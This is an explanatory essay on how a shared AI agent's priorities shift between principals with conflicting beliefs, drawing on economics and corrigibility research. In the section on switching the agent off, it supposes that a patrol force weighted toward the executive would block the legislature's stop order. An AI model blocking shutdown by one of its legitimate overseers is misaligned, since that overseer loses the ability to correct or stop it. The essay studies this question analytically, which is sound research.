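Principal 1's loss was permanent because a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the later likelihood ratios are. Even a principal with 99.9 percent of the weight loses all of it on the first observation it considered impossible, if the other principal has some weight and considered the observation possible. In the rate formula, the principal's divergence from the truth is then infinite.

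The bargain explains why a Pareto optimal policy gives a principal none of the agent's effort if an event that principal had ruled out occurs. A principal that is certain an event won't happen expects to lose nothing by promising the other principal the agent's whole effort in that event. A policy that still served the first principal in that event would deny the other a gain without making the first better off by its own beliefs.

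If principal 1 had allowed a 1 percent chance of slipping, one slip would have divided its odds by 20 (0.01 / 0.2), and each successful move would have multiplied them by about 1.24 (0.99 / 0.8). Fifteen successful moves would have made up for the slip. On a lake where one move in five fails, principal 1 would still lose its priority in the end, but a slip on the first move would not be enough to determine the outcome.

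A principal's doubt about its own forecast can even stop the drift in priorities. The theorem allows a principal to revise its forecast, because the hidden state of the world can include an unknown frequency of signals, which the principal learns about from the observations. Suppose the legislature is 90 percent sure that signals come on 10 percent of days, but gives a 10 percent chance to the executive's figure of 30 percent. The legislature then assigns anything the force observes at least one tenth of the probability the executive assigns it, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10. If the two start with equal weights, the executive's weight can't exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. Without the legislature's doubt, the executive's weight passed 0.99 after nine signals in 30 days.

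This is a good reason for a principal to include its rival's model among the possibilities. Any probability the legislature gives to the executive's figure is taken from its own, but the loss is small. If signals really come on 10 percent of days, the doubt multiplies the legislature's odds by 0.9 at worst.

### Who survives in a market

Economists have studied the same process with wealth in place of control. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman conjectured in the early 1950s that competitive markets shift wealth to traders with realistic beliefs. In QuantEcon's example, two traders divide a fixed total each period, and their shares of wealth equal priority weights, as in the syndicate with logarithmic utilities. A planner with the right starting weights would divide the total the same way as the market.

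A simulation in the lecture resembles the case of the two mistaken principals. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 each period. The first trader thinks all values are equally likely, and the second expects high ones. When a fair coin decided each period which trader was right, the first still had 92 percent of consumption after 100 periods, on average over 10,000 runs, because its flat forecast led to smaller errors when it was wrong than the second trader's forecast did.

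Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in 1992 that traders with inaccurate predictions need not be driven out if everyone follows a given savings rule. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and showed that, among equally patient traders, the accurate forecasters prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in any Pareto optimal allocation, who survives depends only on beliefs and discount factors (how much each person values the next period relative to the present one), and not on attitudes to risk. Their result covers complete markets, in which people can trade on every contingency, because such markets produce Pareto optimal allocations.

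Discount factors also affect how much influence each principal has, but they act through the utilities and don't change the priority weights. When principals are close in accuracy, a difference in patience can matter as much as the difference in accuracy. Suppose signals come on 20 percent of days, and the executive cares 2 percent less about each successive day of the patrol while the legislature cares equally about all of them. The executive's discounting lowers its effective influence by 0.020 in log odds a day, slightly more than the 0.019 it gains from better forecasting.

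Blume and Easley also found that complete markets favor Bayesian learners whose prior includes the truth and, among those learners, favor the ones with fewer possibilities to learn about. In the patrol example, suppose the executive is right that signals come on 30 percent of days, and the legislature starts by considering every frequency from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If signals arrive at exactly the expected rate, the odds in the executive's favor are about 5 to 1 after 30 days, 15 to 1 after 300 and 48 to 1 after 3,000. The legislature learns the right frequency but never recovers the weight it lost while learning. Still, it loses weight much more slowly than it would with a fixed forecast of 10 percent, which would have put it behind by 100 to 1 after the first 30 days.

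Being as accurate as a rival doesn't guarantee survival, either. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) counts a trader as surviving if its share of the market eventually stays above some fixed positive level. When two traders' forecasts differ but are equally accurate, their shares swing endlessly, so neither survives by that standard, although together they always own the whole market. In a separate paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley show that the survival conditions in the earlier work, including their own, are necessary but not sufficient.

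### When the better forecaster doesn't win

Two changes to these models can reverse the outcome. One is to remove some of the markets. *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, 2013) compares people who know how an economy's income behaves with people who learn about it by Bayes' rule. In complete markets, the learners lose wealth. When some of the contingent claims needed for betting don't exist, wealth moves in a different direction. An earlier version with the same title (Tsyrennikov, Sargent and Cogley, 2012) limits borrowing and allows trade only in a risk-free bond, so traders can't bet directly on the event they disagree about.

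The other change is to preferences. The standard theory uses a single number for both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to move consumption between dates. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, uses separate numbers and finds that, for a broad range of plausible values, traders with less accurate beliefs can coexist with better forecasters or even come to dominate them.

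QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains why. An optimist holds more of the risky asset and earns the extra return that the market pays for bearing risk. An optimist may also save more because they expect high returns. But large speculative positions make wealth more volatile, which lowers its long-run growth. Under the standard theory, these effects always combine so that only the accuracy of beliefs matters. When a model separates risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time, an optimist's savings and risk premium can outweigh the losses from inaccurate beliefs.

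Both exceptions are consistent with the priority-shifting theorem, because each drops one of its assumptions. Borovička's traders don't maximize ordinary expected utility, and an economy with missing markets generally fails to reach a Pareto optimal allocation. But missing markets have a counterpart in the design of a shared agent. If a treaty forbade the patrol force to change its priorities in response to hostile signals, the executive and the legislature couldn't bet on those signals, and their weights would stay the same. Each would give up some of the benefit it expects in return for a stable division of control.

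A market trader who has lost almost everything may still recover by saving, earning a wage or taking a different kind of risk. A principal in the theorem has only its starting weight and its predictions, so it can recover only by predicting better from then on.

### Disagreements that leave the weights alone

The weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula, when both principals give the same probability to everything the agent could observe. They can change even if the principals agree about averages. Suppose both expect signals on 20 percent of days, but one thinks signals cluster, with a 50 percent chance of another the day after a signal. Two signals in a row would multiply that principal's weight relative to the other's by 2.5 (0.5 / 0.2).

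The weights also don't change in response to a disagreement that the observations provide no evidence about, such as the two firms' disagreement over whether alarms are genuine. The agent may see almost no evidence in its lifetime about events that happen once in several decades, such as a surprise attack, so disagreements about them may barely change the weights.

A disagreement about the effects of an action has no influence on the weights until the agent takes that action, because the theorem uses the probability of the observations given the actions actually taken. If the principals differ over whether inspecting foreign ships would calm a border or inflame it, and the force never inspects any, the dispute stays open and shifts no weight between them. The first inspection would provide evidence about what inspections do, and the agent's priorities would begin to shift in response.

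## Is a bargain that rests on conflicting beliefs a good one?

The case for a Pareto optimal policy is that the principals themselves want it. Alice and Bob both prefer the robot that bets on the cake's color to one that always halves the cake, because each expects 27 from the bet and only 20 from the even split. But the bet gives one of them a whole cake, worth 30, and the other nothing, while the even split gives them 40 between them. Here is what they would expect from the bet if they agreed about the color:

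| Shared chance of red | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 30 |

Alice's 27 comes from the first row and Bob's 27 from the last. Their expectations, each based on their own beliefs, add up to 54, but no row has that total.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the parties agree on a choice for reasons that contradict each other. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he argues against the principle that a preference everyone shares should bind whoever decides for the group. His objection applies even when people have thought carefully and can defend what they want. He argues that the decider needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that people's preference for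 it isn't itself a reason, so the decider has to look at why they prefer it. Alice wants the bet because she thinks the cake is probably red, and Bob wants it because he thinks the cake is probably green, so anyone who accepts one of these reasons must reject the other.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a grimmer example. Two men agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. They both choose to fight because each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. If they agreed about the odds, at least one of them would back down.

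The three economists conclude that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, but they don't argue that the duel shouldn't take place. Likewise, if unanimity about the shared robot's bet is spurious, the fact that everyone prefers the bet is not an argument for it, though there may be other arguments.

### Stricter tests for a bargain

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the Pareto principle only for choices whose odds nobody disputes. They call an option a lottery if everyone gives the same probability to each of its outcomes, and they require that when all the members of a group are indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. Tossing a fair coin for the cake would be a lottery in this sense. Betting on its color is not, because Alice and Bob disagree about who will probably get it. Provided there are enough events whose probability everyone agrees on, this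 requirement holds exactly when the group's probabilities and its utilities are both weighted sums of its members':

$$\mathbb{P}^0 = \sum_j v^j\,\mathbb{P}^j, \qquad U^0 = \sum_j w^j\,U^j, \qquad \sum_j v^j = 1.$$

The weights on beliefs, $v^j$, are separate from the weights on goals, $w^j$. The same is true for the agent with two independent imaginary coins, which always halves the cake. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows one member to have all the weight.

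Agreement about odds can be spurious too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people may agree on a probability only because they have different private information, a problem that Mongin and another economist, Pivato, had named "complementary ignorance". Suppose an attack will follow if an enemy has moved both troops and fuel to the border. One principal has seen the troops and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the fuel is there. The other has seen the fuel and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the troops are there. Both put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, and the 2004 condition commits the agent to that figure, although they would know that an attack was coming if they shared what they had seen.

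One could instead respect unanimity only where people agree about what they want. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), which develops a new condition of this kind, Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that this approach also makes the group's goal a weighted sum of its members' goals. In their model, people can hold a range of probabilities, and the group's probabilities must be averages of those its members hold.

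*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) adds a second condition to the usual standard. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if there is also some single belief, which nobody has to hold, that would make all of them prefer it. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks it has a 30 percent chance and puts up the $1 million for half the profit. He expects to gain $800,000 (0.3 × 5 million − 0.7 × 1 million), and he would expect a gain at any chance above one in six. Agnes risks nothing, so both would still want the deal if they agreed on any chance above one in six. The deal meets the second condition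 because it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

The bet on the cake fails because no single belief about the chance of red would make it a gain for both Alice and Bob. If *p* is that chance, Alice gains only if 30*p* > 20, which means *p* is above 2/3. Bob gains only if 30(1 − *p*) > 20, which means *p* is below 1/3. Unlike the comparison of 30 with 40, this argument doesn't require a point of utility to mean the same for Alice as for Bob, because doubling all of Alice's numbers would leave her threshold at 2/3.

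An outsider's chance to profit is also a practical sign that something is wrong with such a bargain. For trades in a single good such as money, the same paper proves that a bargain fails the second condition exactly when it reveals enough for an outsider to make a sure profit. Anyone who learns that Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to the even split knows that she puts the chance of red above 2/3 and he puts it below 1/3. A bookmaker could offer each of them a side bet that pays $1 if the cake is the color they expect and costs them $1.50 if it isn't. Both would accept if they cared only about the average gain, and the bookmaker would make 50 cents whatever the color.

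The no-betting test also distinguishes learning from a transfer of power. If two principals value every outcome alike, any change they both prefer will pass, because the second would still prefer it if she held the first one's belief. The objection therefore arises only when the principals' goals differ as well as their beliefs, so it never applies to the two security firms that count the same gains and losses, however much their forecasts differ.

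As its inventors admit, the test has a loophole, because the single belief can be one that all the parties consider absurd. If the model includes a state in which the new policy brings everyone eternal bliss, the policy will pass even if all the parties are certain that this state won't occur. The result also depends on where the parties start. The test doesn't support replacing an even split with a bet, but once Alice and Bob have agreed to the bet, it doesn't support going back either, since each would expect to lose 7 points by switching. The test therefore makes an agent that always halves the cake acceptable without ruling out the agent that bets.

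*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe was 90 percent sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob was 90 percent sure that it didn't. They bet $100. The only way to find out was to cut the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to come out $35 ahead (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100), but together they were certain to lose the $50 needed to replace the pillow.

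The belief-neutral criterion judges a policy under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. In one version, the planner first decides how much each person's utility counts, and a policy is inferior to another if its expected total utility is lower under every such belief. If Alice and Bob count equally, the bet on the cake is inferior to the even split, because its expected total utility is 30 rather than 40 whatever the chance of red.

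Under the other version, which doesn't need a total, a policy is inefficient if, by every such belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. By Alice's belief, the cake bet gives her 27 and Bob 3. If the robot instead ignored the color, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise halved it, she would still get 27, but Bob would get 6. By Bob's belief, the same arrangement with the names swapped is better than the bet. If the chance of red is even, halving the cake is better for both. The better alternative varies with the belief, but one always exists, so the bet is inefficient.

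This criterion avoids the eternal bliss problem, because a state that all the parties consider impossible has zero probability in every average of their beliefs. But sometimes it gives no answer. Suppose Bob had been 90 percent sure that the pillow was poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open would then be a gain by Bob's belief and a loss by Joe's, and the criterion gives no way to decide who is right. Many decisions by a shared security or military system would be like this, because the forecast that changes the agent's priorities also affects what it should do.

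Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test: everyone must prefer the change under each person's beliefs. Agnes and Barry's deal passes, and the bet on the cake fails again. More recently, Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that a single shared probability may be too narrow a standard for people who can't settle on one. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses which model a planner should choose when they fear that everyone's model is wrong.

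No single one of these tests fully fits a shared agent. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler consider the averaging in the 2004 paper suitable for decisions that a group must make as one, such as whether to wage war, but less relevant to trades that people make for themselves. The contract for a shared agent is a trade between its principals, but the agent's actions under it are decisions for all of them.

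### Would the disagreement survive a conversation?

These tests take conflicting beliefs as given. Aumann's 1976 theorem shows that people's beliefs cannot conflict if they share a prior and their current beliefs are common knowledge.

In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob both started at 50 percent, and each then received an independent tip that is right 90 percent of the time. Alice's tip was "red" and Bob's was "green", which gives them the beliefs in the original example. When Alice announces that she is 90 percent sure of red, Bob can work out what her tip was. Two equally reliable tips in opposite directions cancel out, so he moves back to 50 percent. Alice does the same when Bob announces his belief. The bet is now worth only 15 to each of them, so both want the robot to halve the cake.

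Brunnermeier and colleagues list three possible sources of disagreement: different information, different priors and mistakes in updating. Aumann's result and the later no-trade theorems rule out different information as the whole explanation, which leaves the other two. Critch chose different priors when Filan asked him. Brunnermeier and colleagues emphasize mistakes, such as overconfidence in one's own evidence. If mistakes explain the disagreement in a particular case, a bet between the principals rewards whoever made the smaller mistake, which is a poor reason to give someone control of an agent.

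Critch's first paper and the one with Russell both say in a footnote that the principals need only have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the agent can't mediate. This is still a strong assumption, because Alice must know that Bob is 90 percent sure of green and conclude that his opinion is no evidence about the cake, and Bob must think the same of hers. Two people who respected each other's judgment would probably each move toward the other's estimate.

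Critch suggests a way to find the beliefs the principals would settle on. Each principal states what they would believe given what the other believes, and a procedure looks for a pair of beliefs that fits both statements. If Alice and Bob would each move a quarter of the way from their starting belief to the other's final belief, they settle at 74 and 26 percent for red. The bet is then worth 22.2 to each, so they still want it. If each would move halfway, they settle at about 63 and 37 percent, the bet is worth 19, and they prefer the even split. Critch notes that the procedure can fail to give a unique answer. If each would adopt the other's opinion, for example, every shared probability fits.

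He also considers a principal who knows that the other has seen something she hasn't, and who might give up some of her priority weight for that information. Suppose the weights divide a robot's ten working hours equally between Alice and Bob, and Bob has a map that would double what Alice gets out of each hour. With the map, two and a half hours would be worth as much to her as five hours without it, so she could give up as much as half her weight without being worse off.

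But Bob might prefer to bet on what he knows. If he has seen that the cake is green and Alice takes his certainty for a difference in outlook, the bet brings him 30 and her nothing. His eagerness to bet should make her suspect that he knows something. Critch and Russell leave to future work how principals might exchange information for weight, so the theorem applies only after the principals have finished learning from each other.

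### Reasons to let the principals bet

One could reply to the charge of spurious unanimity that the principals are entitled to use their own judgment. Alice and Bob know what they disagree about and what they could lose. Mongin himself partly allows for this reply, because he distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide. If everyone votes for the same candidate, though some would have preferred another, democratic sovereignty can make the result legitimate even though the Pareto principle doesn't apply. Similarly, a contract both principals signed may bind them because they consented to it, whether or not it is good for them.

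Brunnermeier and colleagues answer that even a libertarian allows limits on choices that harm others. Alice expects the bet to bring her 7 points more than the even split and Bob 17 fewer. Bob doesn't see it as a harm, because he expects to win. The three economists call this an externality, although, according to a footnote, one of them disagrees with this use of the word.

The appeal to the principals' own judgment is much weaker when they act for other people. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler can imagine someone defending a person's right to bet on their own beliefs, though they don't hold that view. They can't imagine anyone defending a pension fund the same way after it earned half the market's return because it put too much weight on favorable outcomes. A government is more like the pension fund. If it bets its influence over a military system on a forecast, most of those who would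 lose if the forecast is wrong are citizens who had no part in making it.

Another reply is that nobody can say whose belief is wrong. The same three economists see no meaningful way to determine the probability of a war in the Middle East over the coming year, as one could for a series of coin tosses. This is a good reason not to let an agent's designers replace the principals' beliefs with their own. But the no-betting and belief-neutral tests don't require anyone to know the true probability. To check the second condition of the no-betting test, a regulator needs to know only how the parties value the outcomes, not what they believe. The difficulty is that two governments negotiating over a shared AI system have no regulator above them, so they would have to apply the test to themselves and turn down a deal that each thinks would benefit it.

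The best reply is that parties who can't agree on a contract may build the rival systems that Critch fears. Suppose that if talks fail, Alice and Bob each build their own robot, and the faster one takes the whole cake, slightly damaged and worth 28. Each is 80 percent sure of winning, so each expects 22.4 from the race. Both would therefore reject the even split, worth 20, but accept the bet, worth 27.

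The bet passes the no-betting test when compared with the race, because if Alice and Bob both gave even odds to the color and to the winner of the race, each would expect 15 from the bet and 14 from racing. The bet also does better on the belief-neutral criterion with equal weights, since under every belief it yields a total of 30 and the race yields 28. The even split would be better than both the bet and the race, but neither Alice nor Bob would sign it.

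This defense works only while both sides are so confident of winning the race, and their confidence is as contradictory as their beliefs about the cake, since they can't both have an 80 percent chance of winning. If each thought their own chance was below 5/7, or about 71 percent, they would prefer the even split to racing and would no longer need the bet to keep them from building rival robots. If they do need the bet, it must also hold after one of them has lost it. Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, provided the principals are still willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled.

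## What happens when principals can leave, renegotiate or give separate orders?

The theorem assumes that the principals have no control over the agent once it is running. In practice, a principal who was losing influence would try to regain it.

Asking for a new contract is the mildest of these options, but if the policy is Pareto optimal, no new contract can help one principal without hurting the other. Critch points out that the condition an action must meet after a given history refers only to the current priority weights, the principals' updated beliefs and the actions still to come. It doesn't refer to what the agent did earlier or would have done after some other history. He adds in a footnote that this can explain why the sunk cost fallacy is a fallacy. At every point, then, the rest of the policy maximizes a weighted sum of what the principals now expect, so any change that helps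 one of them makes the other worse off. Once the cake turns out to be red, for example, Bob would like to reopen the contract, but every alternative gives Alice less than the whole cake.

This covers only deals about the agent's conduct. Halving the red cake would leave Alice 10 worse off and Bob 20 better off. If Bob owned a bottle of wine worth 12 to each of them, he could trade it for half the cake. Alice would then have 32 instead of 30, and Bob would have 8 more than before.

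The framework also assumes that the principals revise their beliefs only by updating on what the agent observes. Critch told Filan that people also change their minds just by thinking, and he called this omission a major shortcoming. Suppose Bob reconsiders before the robot has seen the cake and comes to agree with Alice that it is 90 percent likely to be red. The bet is then inefficient under their shared belief, as it is under the belief-neutral criterion, and both would now sign a new contract for a lottery that ignores the color.

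### Acting as if a new deal will come

An agent can make such deals impossible before anyone proposes them. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in 2021 in which one principal likes tea and the other likes coffee. The agent makes one cup of each per step, but it can switch permanently to making two cups of coffee or two cups of tea. The principals share their beliefs, so Harsanyi's formula applies, and any unequal weighting makes the agent specialize immediately. But the tea drinker might later find a diamond that is worthless to her and worth 1,000 cups to the coffee drinker. She would trade it for control of the agent, but not if the agent can no longer make tea.

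Turner proposed that the agent act as if renegotiation will occur. If θ is the coffee drinker's weight, the agent scores each state by

$$\theta u_c + (1-\theta)u_t + \frac{p}{1-p}\left[\theta V_c + (1-\theta)V_t\right].$$

Here $u_c$ and $u_t$ are the coffee and tea the agent makes now, and $V_c$ and $V_t$ are what it could still achieve for each principal if told to serve that principal alone. At each step, such an instruction arrives with probability $p$.

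With a weight of 0.6 on coffee, specializing in coffee scores 1.2 per step, while making both drinks scores 1. Suppose the agent values each step 1 percent less than the one before. From its starting position, it could still achieve about 199 for whichever principal took over. After specializing in coffee, it could achieve 200 for the coffee drinker and nothing for the tea drinker, a weighted average of 120. The agent therefore keeps making both drinks if $p$ is above roughly 1 in 400.

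The proposal does much less for a principal who has already lost most of her weight, because the agent multiplies the value of each principal's preserved options by the same weights. If the coffee drinker's weight were 0.99, the agent would keep the tea option open only if $p$ were close to one half. Turner presented the idea as a first attempt and noted a more basic limit, that an agent's ability to serve each principal is of no use if they can no longer correct it.

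### The price of signing

A principal with little weight in the agent's decisions may still have an alternative to sharing the agent. Negotiators call the best such option a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), and Critch lists it first among the problems his theorem leaves open. The theorem identifies the Pareto-optimal policies, under which no principal can do better without another doing worse, but some of these policies give a principal less than she could get on her own.

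Suppose Alice could get 28 without Bob. The contract that bets the whole cake on its color gives each of them 27, so she won't sign it. The next corner of the polygon gives her 29 and Bob 18. If Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11, both corners are optimal, and so is any lottery between them. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives Alice 28 and Bob 22.5. The robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red, and if it is green, tosses the coin to decide whether Bob gets all of it or half.

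The theorem alone doesn't determine this lottery, because every point on the edge between the two corners satisfies it. Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves and each point has its own weights. He also notes that Alice may exaggerate how good her alternative is so that Bob offers her more.

### When a principal can leave at any time

The contract has to be better than the principals' alternatives when they sign it and, if they can leave later, after every observation as well. Economists call the ability to leave later "limited commitment", and they have studied it mostly among people who have the same beliefs but different luck.

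Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, considers two people with random incomes who want to insure each other but can't be forced to pay. In one of his examples, each period one person receives 1 and the other receives 0, with even odds of who gets which. Both value consumption at its square root and care half as much about each period as about the one before. Anyone who refuses to share never receives help again. Equal sharing forever is worth 1.41 to each person. Equal sharing breaks down because whoever receives the 1 can keep it and live on their own income from then on, which is worth 1.5.

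They can still do nearly as well as under equal sharing. If the person with the income hands over 0.36 instead of 0.5, staying is worth exactly 1.5 and that person has no reason to leave. Each then averages 0.70 per period, compared with 0.71 under equal sharing and 0.5 alone. A planner would choose this division if it gave a weight of 4/7 to whoever has the income and 3/7 to the other. The larger weight therefore moves with the income, to whichever person is tempted to leave.

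The long-run effect of the threat to leave depends on patience, as the published version, Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996), also emphasizes. If the two people in the example valued each period at more than about 59 percent of the one before, equal sharing would hold. Kocherlakota proves that if any full-insurance arrangement holds, every efficient arrangement eventually settles into one. If none does, the division keeps changing, and its long-run pattern doesn't depend on the initial split. Under the priority-shifting theorem, by contrast, the starting weights always remain a factor in the current ones.

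Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon developed a general way to calculate such contracts. Marcet and Marimon (1992), in *Communication, Commitment, and Growth*, had computed efficient arrangements for growing economies with incentive constraints. *Bailouts and Redistribution* (2025), which uses their later method, explains why the problem is hard: a constraint on today's choice depends on what the contract promises for the future, which rules out the standard step-by-step solution. The method gets around this by recording the promises in the weights. In the notation of *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (2025), a party with weight $\theta$ enters the next period with weight

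$$\theta + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is zero if the party is content to stay, and otherwise is just large enough to keep it from leaving. The increase is permanent unless something later offsets it, such as a similar increase for the other party.

*Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns* (Beker and Espino, 2015) combines the two forces in a model of a stock market where one trader has correct beliefs and the other is permanently too pessimistic about how long economic expansions last. If contracts were binding, the accurate trader would end up with the wealth, as in Blume and Easley's complete markets. The model instead allows only arrangements that neither trader would ever want to leave to live on their own income. The pessimist still loses influence because of inaccurate forecasts, but the right to leave keeps the pessimist's consumption permanently above some positive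 level.

That floor exists because the pessimist has an income to fall back on, so a principal who has put everything into the shared agent has no such floor.

### Stopping the patrol force

The example of the executive and the legislature shows how far the right to leave can limit a shift in priorities. Suppose the force can take a forward posture, worth 30 to the executive and 0 to the legislature, or a middle posture, worth 20 to each. It goes forward when the executive's weight is above 2/3. After nine signals in a month, that weight is 0.99, so the force goes forward and the legislature gets nothing. The legislature may not have expected this, since the losing principal's estimates in the frozen lake experiment stayed high until the agent turned.

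Now suppose the legislature can stop the force, as countries have withdrawn their troops from allied forces, and that stopping is worth 10 to the legislature and nothing to the executive. The legislature would stop a force that always went forward, so that policy would get the executive nothing. If the force goes forward with probability $q$, the legislature expects 20(1 − $q$), which is at least 10 only if $q$ is no more than one half. At that limit, the policy is an even lottery between the two postures, which gives the executive 25 and the legislature 10.

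Adding $\lambda = 0.485$ raises the legislature's weight from 0.01 to 0.495, half the executive's 0.99. When the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the executive's is exactly 2/3, the point where the two postures tie and the force can choose between them by lottery.

If the legislature can still stop the force after the lottery sends it forward, it will, because it would rather have 10 than 0. It might hold back if it expects better days later. Suppose the force draws again every day, stopping it is worth 10 a day from then on, and the legislature values each day at 90 percent of the one before. The legislature gets nothing on a forward day, so later days must make up the difference, and the force can go forward on at most four days in nine. If the legislature valued each day at less than half of the one before, the force could never go forward.

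Before they learn the facts, the principals may prefer to give up the right to leave. Suppose Alice and Bob can each walk away with something worth 10 once they know the cake's color, but must decide before the robot draws its lottery. The best the robot can do for the winner of the bet is an even lottery between the whole cake and half, so the winner expects 25 and the loser 10. Going by their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect 23.5 from this contract, compared with 27 from a contract that neither can leave, so both would give up the right. But if they agreed that red and green were equally likely, each would expect 17.5 with the right to leave and only 15 without it. The right insures them against their own mistaken forecasts, but they don't want it because neither expects to be mistaken.

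### Who may switch the agent off?

All this assumes that the agent lets the legislature stop it. A force that gives the executive 99 percent of the weight would score higher by blocking the stop order, since going forward scores 29.7 (0.99 × 30) and being stopped scores 0.1 (0.01 × 10). The original contract would even call for blocking it if each principal was confident enough beforehand that it would end up with most of the weight.

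Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the usual definition, from Nate Soares and colleagues: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. This is clear enough with one principal, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do when one principal asks it to stop and another asks it to carry on.

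One well-known argument for why an agent would accept shutdown also weakens when there are two principals. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the robot is unsure how good its action is for the human, waiting can be best, because the human will stop only a bad action. The game has one human, though it is meant to represent cases with many. But the patrol force already knows that the forward posture gives the legislature nothing, so it learns nothing from the legislature's stop order, and uncertainty gives it no reason to obey.

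Recent work mostly extends corrigibility in directions other than serving several principals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent devoted to keeping its principal able to correct it, and its examples all concern a single principal. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) adds more agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to turn any goal into one that accepts updates. The original goal could in principle be a weighted sum of two principals' utilities, but someone would still have to decide whose updates count.

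*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) comes closer to what a shared agent needs. It replaces the shutdown button with requests in general, and requires the agent to comply only in specified circumstances. The patrol force, for example, could have to comply when either principal asks, or only when both do. If either request is enough, the legislature keeps its 10 and the force can go forward only half the time. If both must ask, the executive will refuse, and the legislature again gets nothing.

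The first rule seems safer, but it gives a principal with a good alternative a lot of power. If stopping the force were worth 20 to the legislature, the force could never go forward, no matter how well the executive had predicted the signals. If stopping it were worth more than 20, neither posture would keep the legislature in the arrangement.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. It describes building a corrigible agent with safeguards against misuse as an unsolved problem, and treats the choice of whose interests take precedence as a matter of governance, not purely a technical one. The patrol force example supports this, because the stopping rule alone determines whether the legislature gets 10 or 0.

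### Separate orders to the same agent

Principals might also keep directing the agent without consulting each other. Economists use the term common agency for situations in which several principals separately set terms for one agent. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) traces the model to papers by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston from 1985 and 1986. In the version in *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026), the principals make their offers simultaneously and independently, and the agent, who has private information, then responds to all of them.

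With a single principal, economists can simplify such problems by having the agent report its private information directly. This simplification fails under common agency because the agent also knows what the other principals have offered. The menu theorem shows that principals can instead each offer a menu for the agent to pick from, and still reach any equilibrium outcome they could reach with more complicated rules.

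Separate payments can lead to very different results from a joint contract. Suppose the patrol force takes whichever posture earns it the larger total payment, and each unit of payment lowers the payer's utility by one point. The executive would pay up to 10 to move the force forward, and the legislature would pay up to 20 to keep it in the middle. In one equilibrium both offer 10 and the force stays in the middle. The executive pays nothing and ends with a utility of 20, while the legislature pays 10 and ends with 10. The priority weights don't affect this outcome, so nine signals in a month wouldn't change it.

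If the payments were only points in the agent's objective and the principals gave up nothing to offer them, there would be no equilibrium, because each principal could always outbid the other by offering more points.

Roger Myerson showed in 1982 that an equilibrium may not exist even when nobody can bid without limit. In his example, each principal has its own agent, so it isn't a case of common agency. Roberson (2026) works through the example in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*. Each agent knows privately whether the right action is A or B, which are equally likely. After hearing the agent's report, the principal can choose A, B or a safe action, C. The principal gets 6 for the right action, 5 for the safe one and 0 for the wrong one.

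The members' interests are different. A member gets 1 from the right action and nothing from C. The wrong action pays the first member 2 if the other principal chooses A or B, but only 1 if it plays safe. For the second member these payoffs are reversed. Each principal's best choice therefore depends on the other's:

1. If principal 2 plays safe, the first member gains nothing by lying, so principal 1 acts on the reports.
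2. If principal 1 acts on the reports, the second member gains nothing by lying, so principal 2 does the same.
3. Once principal 2 acts on the reports, the first member does better by lying, so principal 1 plays safe.
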